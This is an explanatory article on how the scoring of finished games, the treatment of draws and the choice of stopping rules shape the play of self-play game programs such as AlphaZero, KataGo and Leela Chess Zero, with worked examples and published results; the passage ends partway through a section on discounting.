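# How the objective is specified in self-play reinforcement learning, and how it shapes the way programs play

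## How a program learns a game by playing against itself

In self-play reinforcement learning, a computer program learns a game by playing against itself many times, without being given examples of good play. A training procedure uses the results to adjust how the program judges positions and chooses moves. The best-known programs of this kind are AlphaGo Zero (2017) and AlphaZero (2017 to 2018), both from the London company DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero learned Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to control more of the board than the opponent. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Both programs became stronger than any human player.

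Long before AlphaZero, game programs combined a search function, which looks ahead through possible continuations, with an evaluation function, which rates each position with a number. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still used it. In these chess programs, experts built the evaluation function by hand, assigning values to features such as a knight or a safe king. AlphaZero keeps both parts but learns the evaluation from its own games. Apart from the rules of movement, the only information about good play that its designers supply is the score of a finished game.

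Someone has to decide how that score is set, for instance how much a draw is worth, or whether winning by fifty points should count for more than winning by one. The decision affects how the trained program plays. Noughts and crosses is complex enough to show most of the steps by which the score at the end of a game influences the choice of a move.

### The basic terms on a small board

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and the training process assigns a number, called the reward, to what happens. Sutton and Barto, in the second edition of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describe the field as the study of learning what to do to make this number large over the long run. In general, an objective is whatever quantity designers build a system to maximize, such as the expected reward.

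In noughts and crosses, the reward is usually 0 for every move until the game ends, and then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This final reward is called the outcome, written z. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. A program that has scored a position for one player can therefore get the opponent's score by changing the sign.

Take this position, with X to move:

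```
 X | O | X
---+---+---
   | O |
---+---+---
 O | X |
```

Only the left edge, the right edge and the bottom right corner are empty. X moves, O replies, and X fills the last square. X can still complete the right-hand column by taking both the right edge and the corner.

A policy is a rule that gives each possible move a probability in each position. A beginner's policy for X might give each of the three squares one chance in three. The value of a position is the expected outcome from there, given how both sides will play on, and the last condition matters a good deal. Suppose X takes the right edge. An opponent who tosses a coin between the two remaining squares will block the column half the time, so X wins half the games and draws the other half, and the value is +0.5. Against an opponent who always blocks, the same position is worth 0. (Taking the left edge leads to a draw whatever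 O does.)

Values have to come from somewhere. Sutton and Barto work through a method for noughts and crosses that keeps a table with one number for every position, the current estimate of X's chance of winning. Positions with three Xs in a row get 1. Lost positions and full boards without a winner get 0, since in this example a draw is no better than a loss. Everything else starts at 0.5. The program then plays many games, usually choosing the move that leads to the highest number and now and then trying another at random, because otherwise it would never reach some positions at all. After each move of the usual kind, it shifts the number for the earlier position a fraction α of the way towards the number for the later one:

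V(earlier) ← V(earlier) + α [V(later) − V(earlier)]

With α = 0.1, the value of a position that leads directly to a win rises from 0.5 to 0.55. In later games the value of the position before it rises a little too, and in this way the result gradually affects the values of earlier positions, back to the opening.

Sutton and Barto's program learns against a fixed opponent who makes mistakes. In self-play the opponent is the learning program itself or an earlier copy of it, so the opponent improves too. On the board above, the right edge starts out worth about +0.5 to X, and its value falls towards 0 as the copy playing O gets better at blocking.

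Go and chess have too many positions to store in a table, so a program has to estimate their values, and looking ahead improves even a good estimate. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo Zero uses, simulates many continuations from the current position and averages the estimated values of the positions they reach. After X takes the right edge, the first two simulations might try each of O's replies once, for an average of (1 + 0)/2 = +0.5. But the search favours replies that are good for O, so most later simulations have O block, and the average falls towards the correct value of 0.

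### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the table in the small example with a neural network. A neural network is a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. This one takes a position s and produces two outputs, (p, v) = f_θ(s). The first, p, is a policy, which gives a probability for every move, including a pass. The second, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the value of the position for the player to move. The parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

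Before every move the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. For each move a from each position s in the tree, the search stores a visit count N(s, a), the sum W(s, a) of the values found beyond that move, their average Q(s, a) = W(s, a)/N(s, a), and the probability P(s, a) that the network gave the move in advance. Each simulation starts from the current position and at every step follows the move with the largest sum

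Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) = c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the move's average result so far in the search. U is a bonus that favors moves the search has rarely tried. The sum Σ_b N(s, b) is the total number of visits to all the moves b available in that position, and c_puct is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position and the network gives some move a probability of 0.2. If none of them tried the move, its bonus is 0.2 × 10/1, or 2 times c_puct. If 19 of them did, the bonus is 0.2 × 10/20, or 0.1 times c_puct. The network's probabilities therefore have more influence on the early simulations, and the average results have more influence on the later ones.

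When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it. The search uses the resulting v to update N, W and Q for every move along the path, changing the sign of v for the opponent's moves. If the simulation reaches the end of a game, the search uses the result given by the rules instead of an estimate.

The finished search yields a second set of move probabilities, π, based on the visit counts at the current position:

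π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ)

The temperature, τ, controls how much the program varies its moves. At τ = 1, it plays a move with 800 of the search's 1,600 visits half the time. As τ approaches 0, it almost always plays the most visited move. Silver and colleagues set τ to 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game and close to 0 after that. They also added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the starting position of each search, so that any legal move could be explored.

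The program plays both sides like this until the game is over, then scores it as +1 or −1. The designers must also decide how to score a board and when to stop. For every position, the program stores the position s, the search probabilities π and the outcome z from the point of view of the player to move. If Black won, z is +1 wherever it was Black's turn and −1 wherever it was White's. These labels are crude, because a game that Black almost lost at move 40 gets the same ones as a game that Black controlled throughout. The program can tell good positions from bad only by averaging over many games. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) notes that a game on the full board often runs past 250 moves. A single outcome determines the labels for all of those positions.

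Training then changes θ in small steps so as to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network was:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. If the network gave v = 0.4 and the player to move went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36; if that player lost, it is 1.96. The term is smallest on average when v equals the average of z, so v becomes an estimate of the expected outcome.

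The second term compares the two sets of move probabilities. πᵀ log p multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability for it, and adds up the products. The term has a minus sign in front, so it is smallest when p equals π. If the search gives a move 0.8 and the network gives it only 0.1, the move adds 1.84 to the loss. It adds 0.18 once the network also gives it 0.8.

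The last term, ‖θ‖², is the sum of the squares of all the parameters. It discourages values far from zero, which tend to go with memorising particular games. Its weight, c, was only 0.0001.

The adjusted network then guides the next round of searches. A search finds better moves than the network alone, so the network always has something better to copy, and as the network improves, so does the search. To avoid replacing a strong version with a weaker one, Silver and colleagues tested the new version after every 1,000 training steps in 400 games against the best one so far. It took over generating the training games only if it won more than 55 per cent of the test games.

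The first training run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. Three hours in, the program was greedily capturing stones, much as human beginners do. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, 100 games to 0. After 40 days and 29 million games, a larger network beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. AlphaGo Master had first been trained on human games and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

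The search accounts for a large share of this strength. The larger network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with the search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.

In the same paper, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network did (54.3 per cent against 49.0), but the self-play program was beating it within a day of training. One network was trained to imitate experts and the other to win, and they played differently as a result. Some of the gap in strength may also be due to self-play itself, which keeps producing better games to learn from, while an archive of human games stays the same.

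### Three meanings of "objective"

Writers on these systems use the word "objective" for three different quantities: the score of a finished game, the loss, and what the search maximises. Each depends on the result of a game in a different way.

Only the score z defines winning. The designers fix how it is assigned before training starts, and the whole procedure is meant to raise its average. But no step in AlphaGo Zero's training directly adjusts the network towards a higher z.

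Training adjusts the network to lower its loss, and the outcome z appears only in the first term, as something to predict. A lost game that the network predicted correctly, with v = −1 and z = −1, adds nothing to that term, and neither does a correctly predicted win. The second term doesn't contain z, but earlier results still affect the policy indirectly, because they shaped v, and the search that produced π relied on v. This is one reason why it is an open question whether the network itself seeks reward.

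The search maximises Q + U at each step of a simulation, and the program then chooses a move according to the visit counts. Q is mostly an average of predicted results, and includes actual results only where a simulation reaches the end of the game. U depends on results only through P, which the network learned. In a match against an outside opponent, the outcome has no effect on the program, because training is switched off and the program has already made all its moves.

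A change in the score therefore takes time to affect play. If a designer makes a draw worth less, the labels on the stored positions change first. The network's values then change over many training steps, followed by the averages in the search and finally the moves.

### AlphaZero and the expected outcome

When a game can only be won or lost, the value and the chance of winning carry the same information. A v of 0.4 corresponds to a 70 per cent chance of winning, since 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and raising one raises the other. Chess and shogi also have draws. AlphaGo Zero estimated and maximised the probability of winning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that AlphaZero instead estimates and maximises the expected outcome, with z at −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. The formula for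 the training loss stayed the same.

Maximising the chance of winning and maximising the expected outcome can lead to different moves. Suppose a sharp line wins 45 per cent of the time, draws 20 and loses 35, while a safe one wins 30, draws 60 and loses 10. The sharp line is more likely to win, but with a win scored as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, its expected outcome is +0.10, against +0.20 for the safe line. AlphaZero would therefore choose the safe line. Silver and colleagues add that the same approach could take account of "potentially other outcomes", and the loop doesn't require three results or these particular values.

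AlphaZero also dropped the 55 per cent test, so the newest network always generated the training games. It did not use the symmetries of the Go board, which chess lacks. Nearly all other settings were the same for the three games.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported the full results a year later, including a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. With a win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, its average outcome was (155 − 6)/1,000, or about +0.15. A score that counted only wins would have treated the 839 draws as losses. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second in this match, and Stockfish 60 million. In an earlier 100-game match, reported in the 2017 paper and played at a minute a move, AlphaZero won 28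 games, drew 72 and lost none. It also won 91.2 per cent of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, and 61 per cent of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

Training for chess took about nine hours, but on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. Go took 13 days, or roughly 1.5 million chip-hours.

Even a program this strong can play imperfectly. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and Chomp, a game of taking squares from a grid, because they could check its moves in both games against exact solutions. It played both strongly but did not always play optimally. Training pushes v towards the average result of the games the program plays, which can differ from the result under perfect play, as it did for the right edge square in noughts and crosses.

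Researchers still apply AlphaZero's method to new games, as *WallZero* (2026) does for the board game WallGo. Self-play now also works in games where players hide their pieces from each other, such as the wargame Stratego. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) spent only a few thousand dollars on the Stratego program in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. It won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against the four-time world champion, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*.

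## What must be settled before a program can learn to win

The outcome z depends on the rules for ending and scoring a game. In chess these rules are mostly simple, because checkmate ends the game and decides the winner. Go is harder, because human players finish a game by agreeing on which stones are dead, and a beginner cannot judge this.

### Counting a Go board

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Under Chinese rules, each player's final score is the number of their stones on the board plus the empty points that those stones surround. White also receives komi, a fixed number of points that makes up for Black moving first. It is usually 7.5, and the half point rules out ties.

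Human players rarely go on until there is nothing left to capture. They stop when both can see how the game will end, agree on which stones are dead (their owner could not save them if play went on), remove them and count the score. *Terminating and Scoring Go* (2012) notes that these agreements seldom cause controversy among people, but that the problem is hard for computers. OGS, an online Go server, warned its users that its scoring algorithm could misjudge certain positions. When players on another server, KGS, disagree under Chinese rules, they resume play to settle the position, while another of the server's rulesets makes them accept the verdict of a neutral third player.

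A program that starts from random play cannot use this method because it has not yet learned to tell dead stones from living ones. Its early mistakes in judging them would cause errors in z.

The Tromp-Taylor rules, named after John Tromp and Bill Taylor, avoid the problem by counting the board exactly as it stands. Each player scores one point for every stone of their colour and every empty point that reaches only their colour. An empty point reaches a colour if a path of neighbouring empty points leads from it to a stone of that colour. *The game of Go*, the web page that sets out the rules, credits Tromp with the idea of reaching. Because every stone on the board counts for its owner, any position has a score, however chaotic.

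The two methods can produce different winners. In this position on a board of 5 by 5 points, X is Black, O is White, and komi is 2.5:

```
 .  .  X  O  .
 .  O  X  O  .
 X  X  X  O  O
 .  .  X  O  .
 .  .  X  O  .
```

The white stone in the upper left is dead, because Black can capture whatever White adds there, even if White moves first. Human players would remove it and count 7 stones and 8 surrounded points for Black, for a total of 15. White would have 6 stones, 4 surrounded points and 2.5 points of komi, for a total of 12.5, so Black wins.

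Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the stone stays on the board. The three empty points around it reach both colours, so they count for neither player. Black scores only 11, from 7 stones and the 4 points in the lower left. White scores 13.5, from 7 stones, 4 points and the komi, so White wins and z has the opposite sign.

Black can correct this by capturing the stone before passing, which takes two moves, one to the left of the stone and one above it. If White passes in the meantime, Black's score rises to 15, matching the human count. Training under Tromp-Taylor rules therefore rewards a program for capturing dead stones that human players would leave alone.

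Silver and colleagues used Tromp-Taylor scoring for AlphaGo Zero's training games and inside its search, because human scoring is not well defined if a game stops before the boundaries are settled. They scored all test and tournament games under Chinese rules. The difference should seldom matter for a program that captures dead stones before it passes. However, opponents later beat another program, KataGo, by getting it to pass too early.

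KataGo is a Go program that David Wu trained by self-play with far less computing power than AlphaZero needed. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, relaxed the Tromp-Taylor rules slightly. KataGo does not have to capture stones inside an area that an algorithm can prove safe even if its owner passes on every turn. (Black's area on the small board fails this test, because White could eventually capture all of it if Black never replied. Black would still have to take the stone.)

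Japanese rules are harder to adapt. They award points for surrounded empty intersections and captured stones, but not for stones on the board, so players lose points by filling in their own territory. On the small board, Black would lose two points by making the two moves that capture the white stone. In *KataGo planned rules*, Wu, writing as lightvector, asked for a ruleset that doesn't require hypothetical play, or copying or rewinding the game, to find out which stones are dead. KataGo's later rules add two cleanup phases after the main game when territory scoring is used, so that actual moves determine which stones are dead. AutoGo, an open-source program trained by self-play, stays closer to human practice and removes dead stones before counting the score under Chinese rules.

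### When a game stops

AlphaGo Zero's games ended after two consecutive passes or after 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board. The move limit is useful early in training, when play is nearly random. Earlier Go programs ruled out moves that fill in a player's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group safe from capture. Silver and colleagues allowed every legal move, including these, so a weak program could get its own groups captured and keep playing in the space they left. Tromp-Taylor scoring can determine a winner from any position, including one where the game is stopped at move 722.

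In chess, AlphaZero treated a game as an automatic draw when a position occurred for the third time or when 50 moves in a row passed without a capture or a pawn move. (In human tournaments, a player has to claim these draws.) In shogi, the limit was four occurrences of a position. Silver and colleagues also set a maximum length for games of chess and shogi, based on how long such games usually last, and scored any game that exceeded it as a draw. Unlike in Go, where an unfinished game still had a winner, an unfinished game of chess was a draw even if one side was far ahead, which affects wins that take a long time.

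Because of these rules, the value of a position depends on more than where the pieces are. Suppose White can force checkmate in two moves, neither of them a capture or a pawn move. Normally the position is worth +1 to White. If 49 moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move, it is worth 0, because the game ends in a draw before White's second move. AlphaZero's network could take this into account because its input included the number of repetitions, the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the total number of moves.

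Playing out games that are clearly lost also wastes computing time, so AlphaGo Zero resigned when the value from its search fell below a threshold. In a resigned game, z comes from the program's own estimate instead of a count of the final board. If the network wrongly evaluates some kind of position as lost, the program resigns, stores −1 for that side, and trains the network to repeat the mistake.

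To limit this, Silver and colleagues switched off resignation in 10 per cent of the training games and played them to the end. The training procedure then adjusted the threshold automatically to keep the share of resignations in games the program could have won below 5 per cent. Each round of training consisted of 25,000 games, so about 2,500 served as a check. If one side's value fell below the threshold in 2,000 of these, and that side went on to win 160, the error rate would be 8 per cent and the threshold would have to be lower. But because the same program plays both sides, a position that it cannot save still counts as rightly resigned, even if a stronger player could save it.

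KataGo plays all its training games to the end. Once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has been below 5 per cent for five turns in a row, the program searches less on each move and stores fewer of the positions. For instance, when the estimated chance is 2.5 per cent, it keeps a position with a probability of 55 per cent. According to Wu, this takes only slightly more computation than resigning and makes the training labels cleaner and less biased.

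### One network for several sets of rules

Most programs modelled on AlphaZero learn Go on one board size and under one set of rules. KataGo trains on games played under different rules, and its network receives the rules as input along with the positions of the stones.

Komi shows why the network needs this information. If Black finishes 7 points ahead on the board, Black wins by half a point with a komi of 6.5 and loses by half a point with a komi of 7.5. The stones are the same, but z is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. A network that did not receive the komi could only learn an average of the two values, which would be wrong in both cases. KataGo's network receives the komi divided by 15, from the point of view of the player to move, so a komi of 7.5 appears as +0.5 on White's turn and −0.5 on Black's.

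Other inputs describe the rule against repeating positions and whether suicide, a move that removes the player's own stones, is legal. In half the training games, any move that recreated an earlier arrangement of stones was illegal, and in the other half it was illegal only if the same player was also next to move both times. Wu drew the komi at random from a bell curve with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1. In 5 per cent of games the standard deviation was 10, so KataGo also trained on values such as −3 and 17.

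A single network can therefore estimate the chance of winning under many definitions of a win, and the user chooses one by changing the input. Wu introduced this variety mainly to make KataGo more useful to amateurs analysing their games, and thought its effect on the program's strength was very likely limited. KataGo learned to use these inputs because its training games covered a wide range of their values, so it would need new training games to learn a new kind of rule.

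### Chess under altered rules

AlphaZero has no inputs of this kind for the rules of chess, so it must be retrained when the rules change. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) retrained it for each of nine variants in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. Their co-author Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, assessed the resulting style of play.

The team trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on each variant, using the same settings and a million training steps for each. Every trained program then played itself in 10,000 games at one second a move and 1,000 games at one minute a move. To avoid repeating the same game, the team chose each side's first ten moves partly at random, favouring the moves that the search had visited most.

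The table gives the share of draws at both speeds and the estimated value of three pieces, measured in pawns.

| Variant | Change | Draws at 1 second | Draws at 1 minute | Knight | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 88.2% | 97.9% | 3.05 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate=win | Stalemate counts as a win | 86.1% | 97.1% | 2.95 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| No-castling | No castling at all | 84.4% | 96.8% | 2.97 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
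| No-castling (10) | No castling in the first ten moves | 90.0% | 98.5% | 3.14 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 88.9% | 98.8% | 2.95 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may also move two squares from the third rank | 81.0% | 96.4% | 2.72 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
| Torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 71.9% | 89.4% | 2.25 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may move back one square | 91.6% | 99.0% | 2.65 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
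| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may move one square sideways | 88.2% | 98.0% | 1.80 | 2.99 | 5.92 |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 87.8% | 98.1% | 3.10 | 5.34 | 9.42 |

To estimate the piece values, Tomašev and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the faster games:

predicted outcome = tanh(w₀ + w_P·d_P + w_N·d_N + w_B·d_B + w_R·d_R + w_Q·d_Q)

Each d is the difference between the two sides' counts of one kind of piece (pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens). The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to +1. The team chose the weights w that brought the prediction closest to the actual z, then divided them by the weight of a pawn. For classical chess, the results are close to the values chess books teach, roughly 3 for a knight, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

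Eight of the nine variants change which moves are legal. Checkmate is still worth +1 in all of them, but the best way of reaching it changes. In Torpedo chess, pawns reach the far side of the board quickly and become queens, and Kramnik found the games more tactical, with the initiative mattering more. The knight's value falls from about three pawns to little more than two, largely because the pawn is stronger. Without castling, both kings stay exposed for longer, and both sides often attack at the same time. But when castling was banned for only the first ten moves, AlphaZero usually waited and castled later, so it preferred slow, closed positions. In Pawn-sideways chess, 11.4 per cent of all moves were sideways pawn moves, and Kramnik described some of the patterns as "alien" to a classical player.

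Two of these eight variants also needed a new stopping rule. Players could shuffle pawns sideways or back and forth indefinitely, so Tomašev and colleagues no longer counted such moves as progress under the 50-move rule.

Only Stalemate=win changes how a finished game is scored. Stalemate is a position in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. It is a draw in modern chess, although it was a win in shatranj, a medieval forerunner. The variant has the same legal moves as classical chess, but for stalemate z changes from 0 to +1 for the player who forced it and to −1 for the other.

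The effect on play was small and mostly confined to endgames. Some endings with a king and one pawn against a lone king that are drawn in classical chess are now wins. Kramnik had expected many more decisive games, but concluded that the defending side can usually act early enough to avoid such endings. At one second a move, the share of decisive games rose from 11.8 to 13.9 per cent, a difference too large to be chance over 10,000 games. At one minute a move, it rose from 21 games in 1,000 to 29, which could well be chance.

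Scoring stalemate as a win hardly changed the openings. Tomašev and colleagues compared each variant's network with the classical one by the probabilities they gave to the first ten moves of each side. On their measure, where 0 means identical, the distance from classical chess was 2.6 for Stalemate=win, 11.9 for Torpedo and 24.2 for Pawn-sideways. Two training runs under the same rules would probably also differ a little, so 2.6 may overstate the effect of the new scoring.

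These comparisons assume that all ten programs were about equally strong. Tomašev and colleagues thought this reasonable because the rule changes were small, but they had no outside opponents to test the programs against. The stalemate change affected a kind of ending that good defenders can often avoid, so its result doesn't mean that changes in scoring generally matter less than changes in the legal moves. A new value for every draw, for example, would affect most of AlphaZero's games.

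In Stalemate=win chess, 37.2 per cent of the decisive games ended in stalemate. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this figure exaggerates the importance of the new rule, because AlphaZero often forced stalemate in positions where it could also have given checkmate. Both results were worth +1, so training did not favour checkmate.

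## Draws, risk and the length of the game

The designers of a self-play program for ordinary chess must decide how a draw compares with a win and a loss, and whether a quick win should count for more than a slow one. AlphaZero's designers set a draw to 0 and did not make the reward depend on the length of the game.

### What a draw is worth

Some games end only in a win or a loss. Suppose the reward is a for a win and b for a loss, with a greater than b. A move that wins with probability p then has an expected reward of

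p·a + (1 − p)·b = b + p·(a − b)

Since a − b is positive, the expected reward rises whenever p rises. The move with the best chance of winning therefore comes first whether the designer chooses +1 and −1, or 100 and 99. (The scale can still affect training. If a win were worth 0.01 and a loss 0, the exploration bonus in AlphaZero's search would swamp the differences between moves, unless the designers reduced the bonus too.)

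In a game with draws, the only reward the designer really has to choose is the reward for a draw, d. The designer can always set a win to +1 and a loss to −1, because adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which move has the highest average reward. On this scale, d lies between −1 and +1.

This number determines how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a player can accept a certain draw or take a gamble that wins with probability p and otherwise loses. The gamble has an expected reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so it beats the draw only when

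p > (1 + d)/2

With AlphaZero's d of 0, the gamble is worth taking if it wins more than half the time. Football leagues usually give 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. That makes a draw worth −1/3 on the scale from −1 to +1, so the gamble is worth taking if it wins more than a third of the time.

Most choices in a real game involve some chance of all three results. In the earlier example, a sharp line draws 20 per cent of the time and a safe line draws 60 per cent. Their expected rewards are 0.10 + 0.20d and 0.20 + 0.60d, so the sharp line is better whenever d is below −0.25, as it is with football's points. Lowering d hurts the safe line more because it leads to more draws. If two moves lead to draws equally often, changing d does not affect which is better.

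### Why penalising both sides causes trouble

If both players receive −1/3 for a draw, their rewards add up to −2/3 in a drawn game and to 0 in any other. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and the opponents share an interest in avoiding draws. The same is true in football, where a win earns 3 points and a draw earns 1. Two teams that draw both their matches against each other get 2 points each, while two teams that win one each get 3.

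AlphaZero's search can't handle a draw score of −1/3 for both players without changes, because it finds the opponent's value by flipping the sign. If a position is certain to be drawn and is worth −1/3 to White, the search would treat it as worth +1/3 to Black. In a zero-sum game where a draw is worth the same amount d to both players, d must equal −d, so d must be 0.

The alternative is to score a draw differently for each player. In Armageddon chess, a format for breaking ties, a draw counts as a win for Black. White receives −1 and Black +1, so the game is still zero-sum.

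Even designers who are content with d = 0 have a practical reason to worry about draws. When nearly every training game is drawn, nearly every label is 0, and the network learns little about which positions are better. *GameSmith* (2026), which trains language models by self-play on automatically generated games, gives the example of noughts and crosses, where the reward carries no further information once both sides play well. To enter GameSmith's training pool, a game must produce a winner in at least 25 per cent of test games between two simple programs.

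*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) kept d at 0 in chess and changed the search instead. Normally, the search keeps improving its estimate of the opponent's best reply. Joshi's version stops refining it after a fixed number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, then samples replies in the proportions found up to that point. Each side therefore plans against an opponent weaker than itself.

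Joshi played 100 games at each of several visit limits, with 1,000 simulations per move. When the limit was too high to have any effect, most games were drawn. With a limit of 5, there were about as many decisive games as draws, and with a limit of 1, there were more than two and a half times as many decisive games as draws. The extra wins and losses came from weaker play, which Joshi considers necessary for more varied training games. The share of draws therefore depends on how the program searches as well as on its reward.

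### Contempt

Chess programmers changed the value of a draw long before AlphaZero, using a setting called contempt. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor* describes it as an estimate of how much stronger the program is than its opponent, which the program uses as its score for a draw. This lets a stronger program avoid early draws and a weaker one aim for them.

Stockfish's first draw penalty was a simple change to the search, which gave a draw by repetition or under the 50-move rule a negative score instead of zero (Costalba, 2012, *Dev Builds » 20121005-0628*). Users could set the penalty in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Stockfish's evaluation was handwritten, so there was no network to retrain.

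A later version also made the program slower to simplify into a drawn endgame. *Dev Builds » 20171205-0625* (Nicolet, 2017) reports two runs of 20,000 games against the older Stockfish 7. Without the change, the new Stockfish was 121 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 7, and with contempt set to 40 centipawns it was 154 points stronger.

Contempt offered less benefit against equally strong opponents. *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326* (Nicolet, 2018) describes tests of whether contempt weakened Stockfish against its own current version. Settings of 10, 15 and 20 centipawns passed and 25 failed, so the developers made 20 the default.

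These matches still counted a draw as half a win, so a change in the value of draws cannot explain why contempt helped. More likely, Stockfish's search assumed an opponent as strong as itself and so underestimated its chances in complicated positions against a weaker one, an error that the penalty for draws partly corrected. The developers removed the setting in 2021 because, according to *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058* (Nicolet, 2021), no version of it had worked with Stockfish's new neural network evaluation.

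### Predicting wins, draws and losses separately

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that volunteers built to reproduce AlphaZero's results in chess. Its early networks, like AlphaZero's, gave each position a single value. A value of 0 could mean that a draw was certain or that each side would win half the time. Networks trained since July 2019 instead predict the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

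Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) compares two drawn games from the final of a computer championship. In one, Stockfish rated every position from move 22 on as exactly equal, but Leela put the chance of a draw below 50 per cent until about move 50. In the other, Leela predicted a draw from early on.

With three probabilities, a program can calculate the value of a position for any d:

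value = P(win) + d·P(draw) − P(loss)

The same article gives a sample output of 39.5 per cent for a win, 32.4 for a draw and 28.1 for a loss. The position is worth +0.114 with d = 0, about +0.006 with football's d of −1/3, and −0.21 to White under Armageddon rules. The user can therefore change the value of a draw without training a new network.

The developers added such a setting in March 2020, but Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) reports that it had little effect on which openings the program chose. One likely reason is that the main openings lead to draws about equally often between strong players, so a lower d reduces all their values by similar amounts. The predictions also come from training games in which a draw was normally worth 0, and games might end differently if both sides were trying to avoid or reach a draw.

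The developers also tested training the program only on Armageddon games. They found that when strong modern programs play each other from the starting position, White has too little chance of winning. If Black nearly always gets the point, most training games again have the same result, as they do when most games are drawn under ordinary scoring.

Leela's own contempt setting, added in 2023, leaves d unchanged and adjusts the win, draw and loss probabilities to the two players' ratings. This requires the network's predicted draw rate from the starting position. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) gives figures from 43 to 65 per cent for different networks. It adds that the same rating gap has less effect when both players are stronger.

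Contempt doesn't change the move probabilities that guide the search, so a short search tends to return the network's usual openings. The developers therefore recommend examining at least 10,000 positions.

### When the rules supply the numbers

Backgammon players race their pieces around a board according to the roll of two dice, and the first to remove all their pieces wins. If the loser has not removed any, the win counts double or, more rarely, triple. There are no draws, but a program that maximized only its chance of winning would still make mistakes, because it would ignore how much each win is worth.

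TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, learned backgammon by self-play. Its network estimated the probabilities of four results, a single or double win for either side, and the program could combine them using the game's own scoring:

value = P(single win) + 2·P(double win) − P(single loss) − 2·P(double loss)

Suppose a cautious move leads to a single win 60 per cent of the time and a single loss 40 per cent. Its value is +0.20. A bolder move leads to a single win 30 per cent of the time, a double win 25 per cent, a single loss 37 per cent and a double loss 8 per cent. It wins only 55 per cent of the time, but its value is +0.27, so it is the better move.

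A designer would normally have two numbers to choose when a game has four possible results, but here the rules fix both. These values can still change during a match. A player who needs only one more point gains nothing extra from a double win, and should therefore maximise the chance of winning.

### Quick wins and slow wins

AlphaZero's reward for a win is +1 whether the win comes on the next move or a hundred moves later. When several moves are all certain to win, the program has no incentive to choose the quickest. Tomašev and colleagues noticed this in the chess variant that lets players capture their own pieces. About 1 per cent of these captures removed the player's own queen, mostly for no reason and in positions that were already winning. In Go, the same reward leads to careless endgame moves by the side that is ahead.

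The discount factor, γ, is a standard way to make the timing of a reward matter in reinforcement learning. It is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every move until the reward arrives. A move here means a single turn by one player.

Suppose one line wins in 11 moves with a probability of 95 per cent and otherwise draws, while another is certain to win in 15. Their values are 0.95·γ¹¹ and γ¹⁵:

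| Discount factor | 95% chance of winning in 11 moves | Certain win in 15 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| 0.99 | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| 0.98 | 0.761 | 0.739 |

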